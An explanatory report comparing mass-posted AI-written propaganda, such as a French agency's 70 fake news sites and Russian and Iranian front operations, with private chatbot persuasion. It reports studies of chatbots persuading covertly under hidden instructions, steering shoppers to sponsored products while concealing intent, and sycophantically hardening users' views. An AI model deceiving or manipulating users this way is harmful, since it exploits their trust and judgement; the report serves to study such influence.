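# Long personal chatbot conversations and mass-posted AI propaganda: which channel influences people more

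## Two channels of influence and how their effects are measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent text on almost any subject at very low cost, and that text can change what people believe or do. It reaches people in two main ways. In the broadcast channel, someone publishes it for many people at once, as posts, comments, articles or radio items. In the one-on-one channel, a chatbot exchanges private messages with one person and adapts to what that person writes. Both channels raise worries about manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement.

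A French advertising agency used the broadcast channel for an influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. According to Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the agency used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to fill about 70 invented news sites with political articles, most of which drew little visible response from real readers.

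One example of the private channel is a Los Angeles voter's conversation with Claude, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described. The voter, a liberal Democrat, wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two places in the mayoral primary and asked how to vote strategically. Claude advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman.

Like the French case, most of the AI-assisted propaganda that companies have exposed consisted of a great deal of text that few people read. Its persuasiveness is hard to judge without readers, and the small audiences may show only that unknown websites and new accounts are a poor way to reach people. Chatbots already reach many people. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of US adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily.

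### Channel, intent and duration

Typical cases of the two channels also differ in intent and duration, so comparing them cannot show whether the channel, the intent or the duration made the difference. The fake news sites had a commercial operator and gave readers one article at a time. Usually nobody intends the delusions that some people develop in long conversations with an agreeable chatbot, and these delusions build up over weeks.

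Even within the private channel, operators have different aims. Anthropic describes a hostile operator who cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. Companies can also use the channel to sell products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested chatbots that steered shoppers towards sponsored products. When the chatbot could persuade without restrictions, participants picked a sponsored product about 61 percent of the time. Labelling the products and warning participants in advance lowered the rate to 55.5 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent lowered the rate much more, to 40.7 percent.

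In the Los Angeles case, as far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to influence the vote. Influence can arise without intent through sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Most persuasion experiments test whether a chatbot can talk people out of a view, whereas a sycophantic chatbot hardens a view that the user already holds. We can therefore infer little about sycophancy from a weak result in those experiments.

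Both channels can influence people over long periods. A chatbot can have long or repeated conversations with someone over days, weeks or months, and a radio station can repeat a line every day for years. However, most experiments on private chat measure a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), for example, the median conversation on a political issue lasted 14 minutes.

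### Exposure and effect

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) starts from the political scientist John Zaller's idea that people have to receive a message before they can accept it.

**total effect = people targeted × share exposed × effect per exposed person**

Exposure here means that a person received the persuasive message. The product of the first two terms is the reach, the number of real people outside the operation who saw its content.

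Suppose, with invented numbers, that two campaigns target the same 10 million voters. The first posts short messages. 20 percent of the voters see one, and it changes the votes of 0.1 percent of those who do. The second offers conversations with a persuasive chatbot. Only 0.4 percent of the voters have one, but it changes the votes of 5 percent of those who do.

| | People targeted | Share exposed | Effect per exposed person | Votes changed |
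|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000,000 | 20% | 0.1 percentage points | 2,000 |
| Conversations | 10,000,000 | 0.4% | 5 percentage points | 2,000 |

The conversation has fifty times the effect per person but reaches a fiftieth as many people, so the two channels change the same number of votes overall. If the posts had reached only 2,000 readers, they would have changed about two votes, even though the text would have been just as persuasive.

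Chen and colleagues did the same calculation with real figures. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them, under 1 percent, wrote at least two messages. In the team's survey experiment, a conversation moved support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. If the advertisement went to 130 million American adults and the 5-point effect held, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

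They also estimated that a persuaded voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. This ranking depends almost entirely on an assumption about how much of the video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The team asked 12 experts and used the lowest answer, 1 percent, but left the chatbot's effect at its full survey size. With the experts' median answer, 14 percent, the video would cost about $7 per voter.

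Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that exposure tends to vary far more than persuasiveness across digital content. One item may have a million times the audience of another, but it is unlikely to be a million times as convincing. For mass persuasion, this favours whichever channel reaches more people.

The formula doesn't account for effects fading over time. When the same team surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The people exposed may also differ from those in the experiment. A total is most informative for outcomes that add up, as votes do. If one person loses touch with reality after months of conversation, averaging that harm over a million unaffected users makes it appear negligible.

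### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who uncover an influence operation can rarely measure whether it changed anyone's mind, but they can usually see where its content went. Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) uses that evidence to sort operations into six categories. The examples below come from his 2022 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, which explains the scale further. A "community" here is a group of like-minded people who share a source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper.

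| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost each other and that no one else reposts |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it |
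| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, poses a credible risk of doing so, or calls for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation ran |

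A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if its posts never leave that circle, because the categories don't measure audience size. An operation's rating can also change over time. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage spent most of its time in Category Two, but it reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister reposted one of its videos to 1.7 million followers.

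Nimmo was careful to call the result "potential impact". In the Carnegie essay he wrote that "being seen by an audience is not enough for success", although not being seen does indicate failure. Brookings, the think tank that published the scale, presents it as a way to rate operations without measuring changes in their targets' behaviour. This makes the scale practical but is also its main limit. None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 rated above Category Two, as Dark Reading reported in *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The rating is good evidence that those operations spread poorly, but not of how their text affected the people who read it.

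The scale is poorly suited to private conversations. A chatbot that persuades one person has reached one person on one platform, so it would rank at the bottom of the scale or fall outside it, regardless of what that person then did. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a related criticism, that the scale suits operations that seek virality but works less well for those that never needed wide exposure. The paper proposes also considering individual conversations between people and AI, and how far an operation has become embedded in a community.

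### Units for changed minds

Experiments measure how much people change their minds, often in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers ordinarily vary. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports one effect of 0.034 SD and another of 0.36 SD, or 0.05 points and about half a point on its five-point agreement scale.

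The smaller figure, 0.034 SD, is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those it never reached. In this trial, a chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against users' views on universal basic income whenever a natural opening arose, and for many users none did. Assignment to this chatbot raised the share of people who encountered such an argument by 51 percentage points. Reversing the earlier formula, we divide 0.034 by 0.51 to get an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people the arguments reached.

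The intent-to-treat figure is better for estimating the effect on a whole user base, and the larger figure for estimating the effect of the argument on people who receive it. The two are almost the same in a survey experiment, because nearly everyone receives the message. Someone who compares a survey result directly with a field result may therefore mistake a difference in exposure for a difference in persuasiveness.

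### What each kind of evidence can prove

*Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, argues that the only rigorous evidence of digital influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened otherwise. Very little of the evidence on AI meets that standard. The evidence below is ranked from strongest to weakest by how well it shows that a channel changed people. The order would differ for other questions.

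**Randomised experiments** provide the best evidence because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the untreated group shows what would have happened without it. But many pay people to hold a conversation they might never have started, and Velez and colleagues conclude that such studies probably overstate the risk to democracies. Many also measure opinions, which are an unreliable guide to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI conversations raised the signing of a real petition by over 10 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated across their conditions. Experiments can also miss rare harms. If a harm affected one user in 10,000, a trial the size of Velez and colleagues', with 3,160 people, would probably contain no case of it. And no ethics board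 would let researchers try to induce a delusion, so experimental evidence on the gravest outcomes will probably never exist.

Dated **chat logs** show what the person wrote, what the chatbot answered and which of them raised an idea first. They establish whether the person was exposed, which a count of page views cannot do. They can also undermine a claim of influence, for instance by showing that the person already held the belief before the first conversation. What the person would have done without the chatbot is still a matter of judgement, and the logs that become public tend to come from cases that went badly.

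**Company traffic counts** measure how common a kind of conversation is, but not its effect. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or about 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation as the Los Angeles voter did. Even a tiny share of a very large service can be a lot of people. The company chooses the categories and does the counting, which outsiders can seldom repeat.

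**Platform takedown reports** provide nearly conclusive evidence of whether an operation existed and how it worked, but weaker evidence of its influence. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable ones it found and are not typical misuse. It also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach partly reflects the takedown. Operators' own figures can also overstate reach. One operator's dashboard recorded engagement in the millions, which Anthropic could not verify.

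**Court complaints** rank last. A complaint is one side's account, which lawyers write to win and no court has yet tested. It may describe a serious harm accurately, but whether a chatbot caused that harm is in dispute. Chat logs quoted in a complaint deserve roughly the same weight as other logs, reduced somewhat because the lawyers chose what to leave out.

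## A network of seventy AI-written news sites that found almost no readers

The French agency behind the invented news sites is called LKM Company. Anthropic labels the agency's operation GTG-54002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's term for anyone it catches abusing AI. Each of the roughly 70 sites posed as an independent local newsroom and had a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the articles and helped spread them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, around 127 per site, and aimed them at readers on six continents.

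LKM had no consistent politics. Anthropic believes it took whichever side a customer was paying for. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, whose politics have little in common. The best clue to a customer is a set of 318 articles about Congo, which mostly backed the Congolese government on mineral deals and on its tensions with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects somebody with a stake in that conflict was paying, but could not confirm who and found no evidence that a government directed the work. Even if the suspicion is right, it would not explain most of the output, because those articles make up less than 4 percent of the total.

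### How the network produced its articles

LKM registered the web addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran all the sites on the same hosting setup. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalists' work. Every request specified the same machine-readable format, an exact length, and three or four links to other pages on the site, so that software could publish the articles automatically. The operators designed the articles to rank high in search results and signed them with the names of invented journalists.

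LKM had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. As a hypothetical example, one site could present a new border law as overdue firmness and another could present it as cruelty. Some source stories had no political angle until Claude added one. Others came from a different part of the world, and the rewritten versions left out the context needed to understand them. Before language models, this work would have been expensive, because it would have required a staff of writers who knew each country's language and political disputes.

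The sites also exposed the network by publishing more uniformly than independent newsrooms do. On September 11, 2025, they posted almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone varied by region, while X accounts spread the links. The sites' shared hosting then allowed investigators to connect them to a single operator.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because the articles appeared on the network's own sites and X accounts, and investigators found no sign that they had spread further. The network's Congo page became its most shared account in the first few weeks, but this is poor evidence of real readers because fake personas tied to Congo were following the network's accounts at that time.

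### Two campaigns about American technology

OpenAI found a similar lack of readers in two campaigns it exposed in June 2026. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China, that produced comments and cartoons about American technology policy.

OpenAI named the first campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that works for provincial governments. They wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans, and asked for comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. One set of comics was about a grid operator's capacity auction, which sets what power suppliers earn for being available at times of peak demand. The accounts posted this material on X with links to real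 news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction, which few angry electricity customers are likely to follow.

In the second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", the operators attacked US tariffs as an attempt to dominate world technology. They told ChatGPT to draw President Trump in the cartoons and to leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. One of them called the campaign's accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI also connected the campaign to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had exposed their data. The accounts OpenAI examined had few or no followers, and X appears to have suspended all of them.

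OpenAI rated "Tech and Tariffs" Category One because it found the activity on a single platform, with no evidence of breakout. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on both campaigns, gives their ratings as 1 and 2, so "Data Center Bandwagon" is the Category Two. This fits OpenAI's account that that campaign's operators posted on several platforms. The higher rating reflects the additional platforms rather than a larger audience.

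Both campaigns joined arguments that Americans were already having. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area and 40 percent supported them. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already" and that he saw no signs that the interference had succeeded. Joining an existing debate makes any effect very hard to detect, because someone who saw one of the comics and later opposed a local data centre might well have opposed it anyway.

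### Why volume did not bring readers

Language models make text cheap, but publishing ten times as many articles raises exposure only if somebody finds the extra ones.

The clearest evidence that distribution was the bottleneck comes from a batch of tweets in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on the messaging app Telegram, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI later found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. It gives figures for the most viewed and the least viewed:

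| | Views | Account's followers | Views per 100 followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed tweet | over 150,000 | over 600,000 | about 25 |
| Least viewed tweet | 57 | 827 | about 7 |

The same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt, so writing quality is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 times. OpenAI concluded that follower count was the more likely cause. However, this compares only two accounts and is not an experiment, and follower count does not explain the whole gap, since the larger account also got more views per follower. Its followers may have been more active, or X may have shown the tweet to people who did not follow the account. Both explanations attribute the gap to the account rather than the text. The result is also evidence against the idea that people ignore propaganda because an AI wrote it.

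LKM's reach looks small compared with that one tweet's. If each of its 8,913 articles had found ten real readers, a hypothetical figure, the total would be about 89,000. Matching the tweet's 150,000 views would take about 17 readers per article. A view on X may only mean that the tweet appeared on someone's screen, so an article reader counts for more than a tweet viewer. Still, one established account got exposure that 70 new sites would have struggled to match with thousands of articles.

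A new site or account starts with no audience, and publishing more text does not create one. LKM could fill its pages with links to its own articles, but search engines also look for links from other established sites, which are much harder to fake. It could create 250 accounts to comment on X, but if their only followers are each other, their comments circulate inside the network.

A large staff does not guarantee an audience either. OpenAI's February report also covers a Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, and the operators apparently went ahead with other tools. The campaign belonged to a wider programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Yet none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site,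 had 108. According to the operators' own status report, platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days, which left those accounts little time to gather followers.

Lack of credibility was probably a further obstacle, though its effect is hard to separate from that of poor distribution. People have little reason to click on or share an article from an outlet they have never heard of, which is presumably why LKM invented local newsrooms and reporters. CyberScoop notes that some images from Chinese operators look clumsy and that their messages can be too direct, with a poor feel for English and for what spreads online. These flaws could well put readers off, but so few people saw the posts that these cases cannot show how much a more convincing post would have gained.

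The people behind "Data Center Bandwagon" seem to have understood that their problem was finding an audience. In a work report that they gave ChatGPT to edit, they planned to build Facebook accounts with believable daily lives, use groups and recommendations to reach new people, and buy advertisements. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and drafted messages to a YouTuber, hoping to influence what an established channel talked about. AI can also help with this work. The operators asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts automatically and manage their interactions across platforms. Reaching an audience may therefore become easier as models get better at running accounts that people want to follow, even if their prose gets no more persuasive.

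### How far to trust the takedown reports

Takedown reports have several weaknesses as evidence of low reach. Early disruption only partly explains the low readership of LKM's network, which Anthropic counts among the operations it stopped before they could build a real audience. Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network probably had at least four months to attract readers. Banning a Claude account also leaves existing articles online, though it stops the supply of new text.

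Investigators also see only part of the audience. Once an operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer observe it directly and relies on public information and data from other companies. Likes, reposts and comments are public, as are view counts on X, but normally only a website's owner knows how many people visit it. Anthropic's finding of "little observable engagement" with LKM's articles therefore does not rule out readers who left no trace. Nobody outside the agency has a count, but there were probably not many such readers, because a large readership usually produces some links and comments.

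The sites could also influence people through chatbots. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from a group that studies online disinformation, tested how chatbots answer questions on subjects that mainstream news has barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of the 128 relevant answers from each. GDI chose subjects where this was likely to happen, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. But it does mean that claims in an article with almost no human readers can still reach people if a chatbot repeats them. LKM wrote for search engines and covered local disputes in many languages, so its articles could in principle have spread this way, though there is no evidence that they did.

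Operators can fake public engagement figures. The dashboard whose figures Anthropic could not verify belonged to a Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, which ran about a thousand fake X accounts. The platform had a setting for the number of artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. Even real engagement does not measure belief, because people share posts to mock them and can be persuaded by posts they never like or repost. CyberScoop calls engagement by outsiders an imperfect but important indicator.

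A larger uncertainty is how many operations nobody caught. AI companies can report only the misuse they notice on their own models. The Chinese programme behind the Takaichi campaign ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers, where no American company can see the prompts. A network that publishes the same story on dozens of sites within three minutes is also much easier to catch than a patient operator with a few good accounts. Both points suggest that the exposed cases overrepresent careless operations, which would make AI propaganda look weaker than it is. Other biases work in the opposite direction, because operations with big audiences attract journalists and researchers, and companies prefer to publish their most striking cases. In AI companies' reports the first bias is probably stronger, because the companies usually detect operations from their prompts rather than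 their popularity. But nobody knows how many operations are missing, so any correction would be a guess.

The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI has sought money to build data centres in the United States, as CyberScoop points out, and it would benefit if opposition to them looked foreign. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) reports that independent researchers consider the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference thin. OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was driving the opposition, which makes its account more believable. A finding of low reach also suits any company whose product wrote the propaganda. Outsiders can check some of that finding, because Anthropic published a sample of LKM's web addresses and X accounts, but checking gets harder once X suspends an account and its posts disappear.

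Several of these objections don't apply to the tweets from the Rybar batch. Their view counts come from X, and the contrast between those counts doesn't depend on when OpenAI banned the author or on how many other operations went unnoticed. The tweets are better evidence for the distribution bottleneck than any number of failed networks, because each network may have failed for a different reason.

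In May 2024, OpenAI rated none of the operations it had exposed above Category Two. In February 2026, it placed the Rybar operation at the top of Category Three and two others at the low end of Category Four. The ratings were higher partly because the Rybar material travelled through accounts that already had large followings, and the other two operations got their articles onto established news sites.

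## The operations that reached real audiences through people and news outlets

In October 2026, OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating to a Russian campaign in Latin America that it named "Dark Clark". OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, covers Dark Clark and an Iranian campaign that the company named "Bogus Bylines". Both campaigns reached the public mainly through schools, news outlets and other institutions that already had an audience.

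### How a forged email led to a Category Five rating

Dark Clark's rating is based on a trick played on schools in Peru. In May 2026, the operators sent emails that appeared to come from Lima's regional education directorate and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis in the Second World War and killed Poles and Jews. According to BlackSeaNews (2026), a Ukrainian news site, the schools received instructions on May 21 to spend 10 to 15 minutes honouring three Ukrainian political figures on an invented "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity".

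The operators said that some schools complied and sent back photographs, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026). At least one event has outside confirmation, since the Peruvian outlet Extra reported that it took place, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news report about the event then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera. BlackSeaNews reports that the fraud came to light only after two months, when Ukraine's embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning.

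The operation received its rating because the Polish politician responded to it publicly. NPR reports that OpenAI considered it the widest-reaching operation it had found for the same reason. This fits the Breakout Scale, which reserves Category Five for material that prominent people amplify. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, instead links the high rating to fact-checks and official denials. Those are good signs that a claim is circulating, but they don't distinguish Category Five from Category Four.

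So the rating depends heavily on the politician's remark. Without it, the press coverage in Peru and Poland would have supported a Four. A Six, which covers concrete action, could also be justified because at least one school held an event it would not otherwise have held.

It is also debatable whether the crucial step counts as broadcasting. The operators wrote to a limited number of schools while posing as their superiors. Staff who obeyed were following what looked like an order and may not have changed their minds about Ukraine. The broadcasting came afterwards, when journalists reported a real event without knowing who had arranged it.

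### Other forgeries, and the denials that followed

The operators used a similar trick in Ecuador. BlackSeaNews reports that forged instructions told schools to hold a ceremonial pledge of loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American military contractor Blackwater. Some schools held the ceremony. The regional press treated it as a scandal, and the education minister condemned it.

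Other fakes spread as recordings and videos. Johnson describes a TikTok video, apparently part of the campaign, claiming that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. The news organisation Lupa Media reported in March that the claim was false. The operators also produced fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. In Bolivia, during anti-government protests in May, they released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company saying that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial.

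A denial like this is better evidence of reach than a view count that the operators could have bought, because it means officials thought the rumour worth answering. But a government facing street protests might answer a rumour about the capital's water before many people had heard it. The denial also spreads the rumour to people who missed the original. We can't tell from the clip or the denial how many residents believed the rumour.

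### A research centre whose staff did not know who ran it

Dark Clark takes its name from "Mia Clark", an invented person whom the operators presented as the head of the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. The operators hired, paid and directed local researchers using Clark's name. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports, and OpenAI believes they did not know they were working for Russians.

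OpenAI identified more than 60 articles that the centre had published, many of them containing original research. The Russians discussed pay scales, hiring and firing in the reports they wrote with ChatGPT, so OpenAI concluded that they controlled the centre rather than just watching it. The company called the centre the most complex front identity it had disrupted in two and a half years.

It is much less clear what the Russians gained from the centre. Genuine research on the Indian diaspora does little by itself to damage Ukraine's reputation, and the Category Five rating does not depend on it. Perhaps they wanted a respectable institution, with contacts among real experts, that they could use later. If so, OpenAI exposed the centre before it had served that purpose, and its 60 articles are better evidence of the work put into it than of its influence.

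### What ChatGPT did for the operators

The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also used ChatGPT to translate and edit, and sometimes to write fake leaked documents and scripts for the audio clips. People did the hiring, the schools held the events, and most of the audience came through journalists.

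OpenAI compares Dark Clark to complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that a covert operation can still reach the public, but it does little to show that AI made this possible. Translation may have mattered more than it seems, since a head teacher in Lima would probably distrust an official letter in clumsy Spanish. But Russian services could hire translators long before they had chatbots. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the Russians were using AI as a shortcut, and that it "helped get them caught".

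The same reports are also unreliable about what the campaign achieved. Some exaggerated its successes, and others took credit for events the operators had no part in. BlackSeaNews adds that the operators asked ChatGPT to find real incidents they could pass off as their own. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". For the Peruvian case, OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, so the central chain of events doesn't depend on the operators' word. In the published accounts, though, the operators are the only source for the photographs from other schools.

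The operators' habit of claiming credit for other people's work also makes it harder to identify them. They asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) describes Politology as the historical influence branch of the Wagner Group, the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenary organisation. Lautman, citing an investigation of leaked documents by Forbidden Stories and its partners, writes that Russia's foreign intelligence service has since taken over the network. The Dark Clark operators claimed credit for work that others had already linked to Politology, including an invented story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They may have belonged to Politology, or they may have been taking credit for its work too. BlackSeaNews attributes the operation to Politology, but OpenAI could not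 determine whether the same organisation was behind both Dark Clark and the work linked to Politology.

### Articles that editors accepted

AI was more central to Bogus Bylines. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to draft pitches to editors and polish long English articles about the US-Iran war. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. It thought the campaign looked like the work of a firm for hire, but could not identify the firm.

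Linvill argues that AI did more than save the operators time, because it helped them write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. This is plausible because an editor who receives an unsolicited article has little to judge except the writing and the author's supposed biography, and AI can help with both. The operators also need to persuade only that editor to reach the outlet's readers.

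However, some of the placements are much better evidence about editors' judgement than others. Middle East Monitor, based in the UK, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites, and has since taken down the author pages. One of the personas posted on the American site Daily Kos, but in its community section, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication.

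The Iranians also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. This is a better comparison than one between separate campaigns because the same people produced both with the same tool. However, the articles and comments also differed in ways other than where they appeared, such as length.

OpenAI had described a similar split in a Chinese campaign in *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025). The operators posted short comments on X attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. The accounts had few followers, and the comments drew minimal engagement. The operators also had ChatGPT translate Chinese articles into Spanish and expand them into long pieces about homelessness, fentanyl, political violence and other problems in the United States. News sites often published these pieces on the day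 they were generated. OpenAI lists 19 articles, 14 of them in Peruvian outlets.

These operators may have paid news sites to publish their articles. One site labelled an article as sponsored, and the operators used ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation. OpenAI rated the campaign Category Four because the sites had a wide readership, but said it could not establish how much engagement the articles received. A reader who noticed the label might well have trusted the article less than ordinary reporting.

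### A radio station, and an institute with borrowed names

Radio also gives an operation an existing audience, because a station's regular listeners hear an item without having to search for it or follow a new account. Anthropic gave a Category Four rating to GTG-04001, an operation involving Radio Lengo Songo in the Central African Republic. Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that a Russian agent had used Claude to produce material intended to discredit the country's opposition. An opposition group then called for an investigation, but it was reacting to the disclosure, so its call does not show how listeners responded to the material. Politology was also using AI tools in the country. In July, according to Lautman, INPACT reported finding invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected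 to the person coordinating the network's work there.

A Russian-linked organisation called the International Burke Institute took a different approach and reached fewer people. It presented itself as an expert community based in Israel, with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the site, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. They were less careful with the website's text, which did not come from OpenAI's models. An article on Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light.

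The institute listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, it also listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and none of them had heard of the institute. Some of the listed experts had died before the institute was founded, according to Fortune (2026). The institute rejects the charge that it is not a legitimate think tank.

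None of this brought many readers. Typical posts received few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. The scholars did not know the institute had listed them, so they would not have shared its articles with their own audiences. In the Iranian case, articles by fictional authors appeared in real outlets that had readers, including one with nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

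### How far "broadcast is weak" holds

| Operation | Who carried the material | What AI mainly did | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | Schools, the Peruvian and Polish press, a Polish politician | Internal reports, translation, editing | Five |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets | Polishing articles, drafting pitches | Four |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media accounts | Writing comments | Two |
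| Sponsored Discontent, articles | News sites, mostly in Peru, possibly for payment | Translating and expanding articles | Four |
| GTG-04001 | Radio Lengo Songo | Writing material against the opposition | Four |
| International Burke Institute | Its own website, social media accounts and Telegram channels | Writing promotional posts | Low Three |

Broadcast propaganda is weak when fake accounts mass-post it, but not when an operation publishes through an outlet that people already follow. OpenAI found that, of the 30 covert operations it had exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to reach further. Ben Nimmo had already said in May 2024 that operators would struggle without a way to put content in front of people "in a way that seems credible" (Michigan Public, 2024). LKM's 70 invented newsrooms lacked an established audience and reputation.

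However, the ratings alone cannot establish this pattern, because the scale partly produces it. Material that mainstream media repeat uncritically is Category Four by definition, so an article on a large news site would rank above a popular tweet even if nobody read the article. There is less direct evidence of readers than the ratings suggest. Johnson reports that the Iranian articles often drew few comments or social media reactions, and an outlet's 2 million Facebook followers could have seen an article but did not necessarily read it. Dark Clark has the best evidence of an audience, because officials, fact-checkers and a politician responded publicly.

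Placing material in an existing outlet is also hard to automate. A model can write a thousand pitches as easily as ten, but an editor still has to accept each piece, or a publisher has to agree to run it for money. Editors who know about fake authors can check whether a writer exists, and a ministry can warn its schools. These campaigns are therefore weak evidence that making text easier to produce will increase influence proportionately, though AI may let a small team approach many more outlets.

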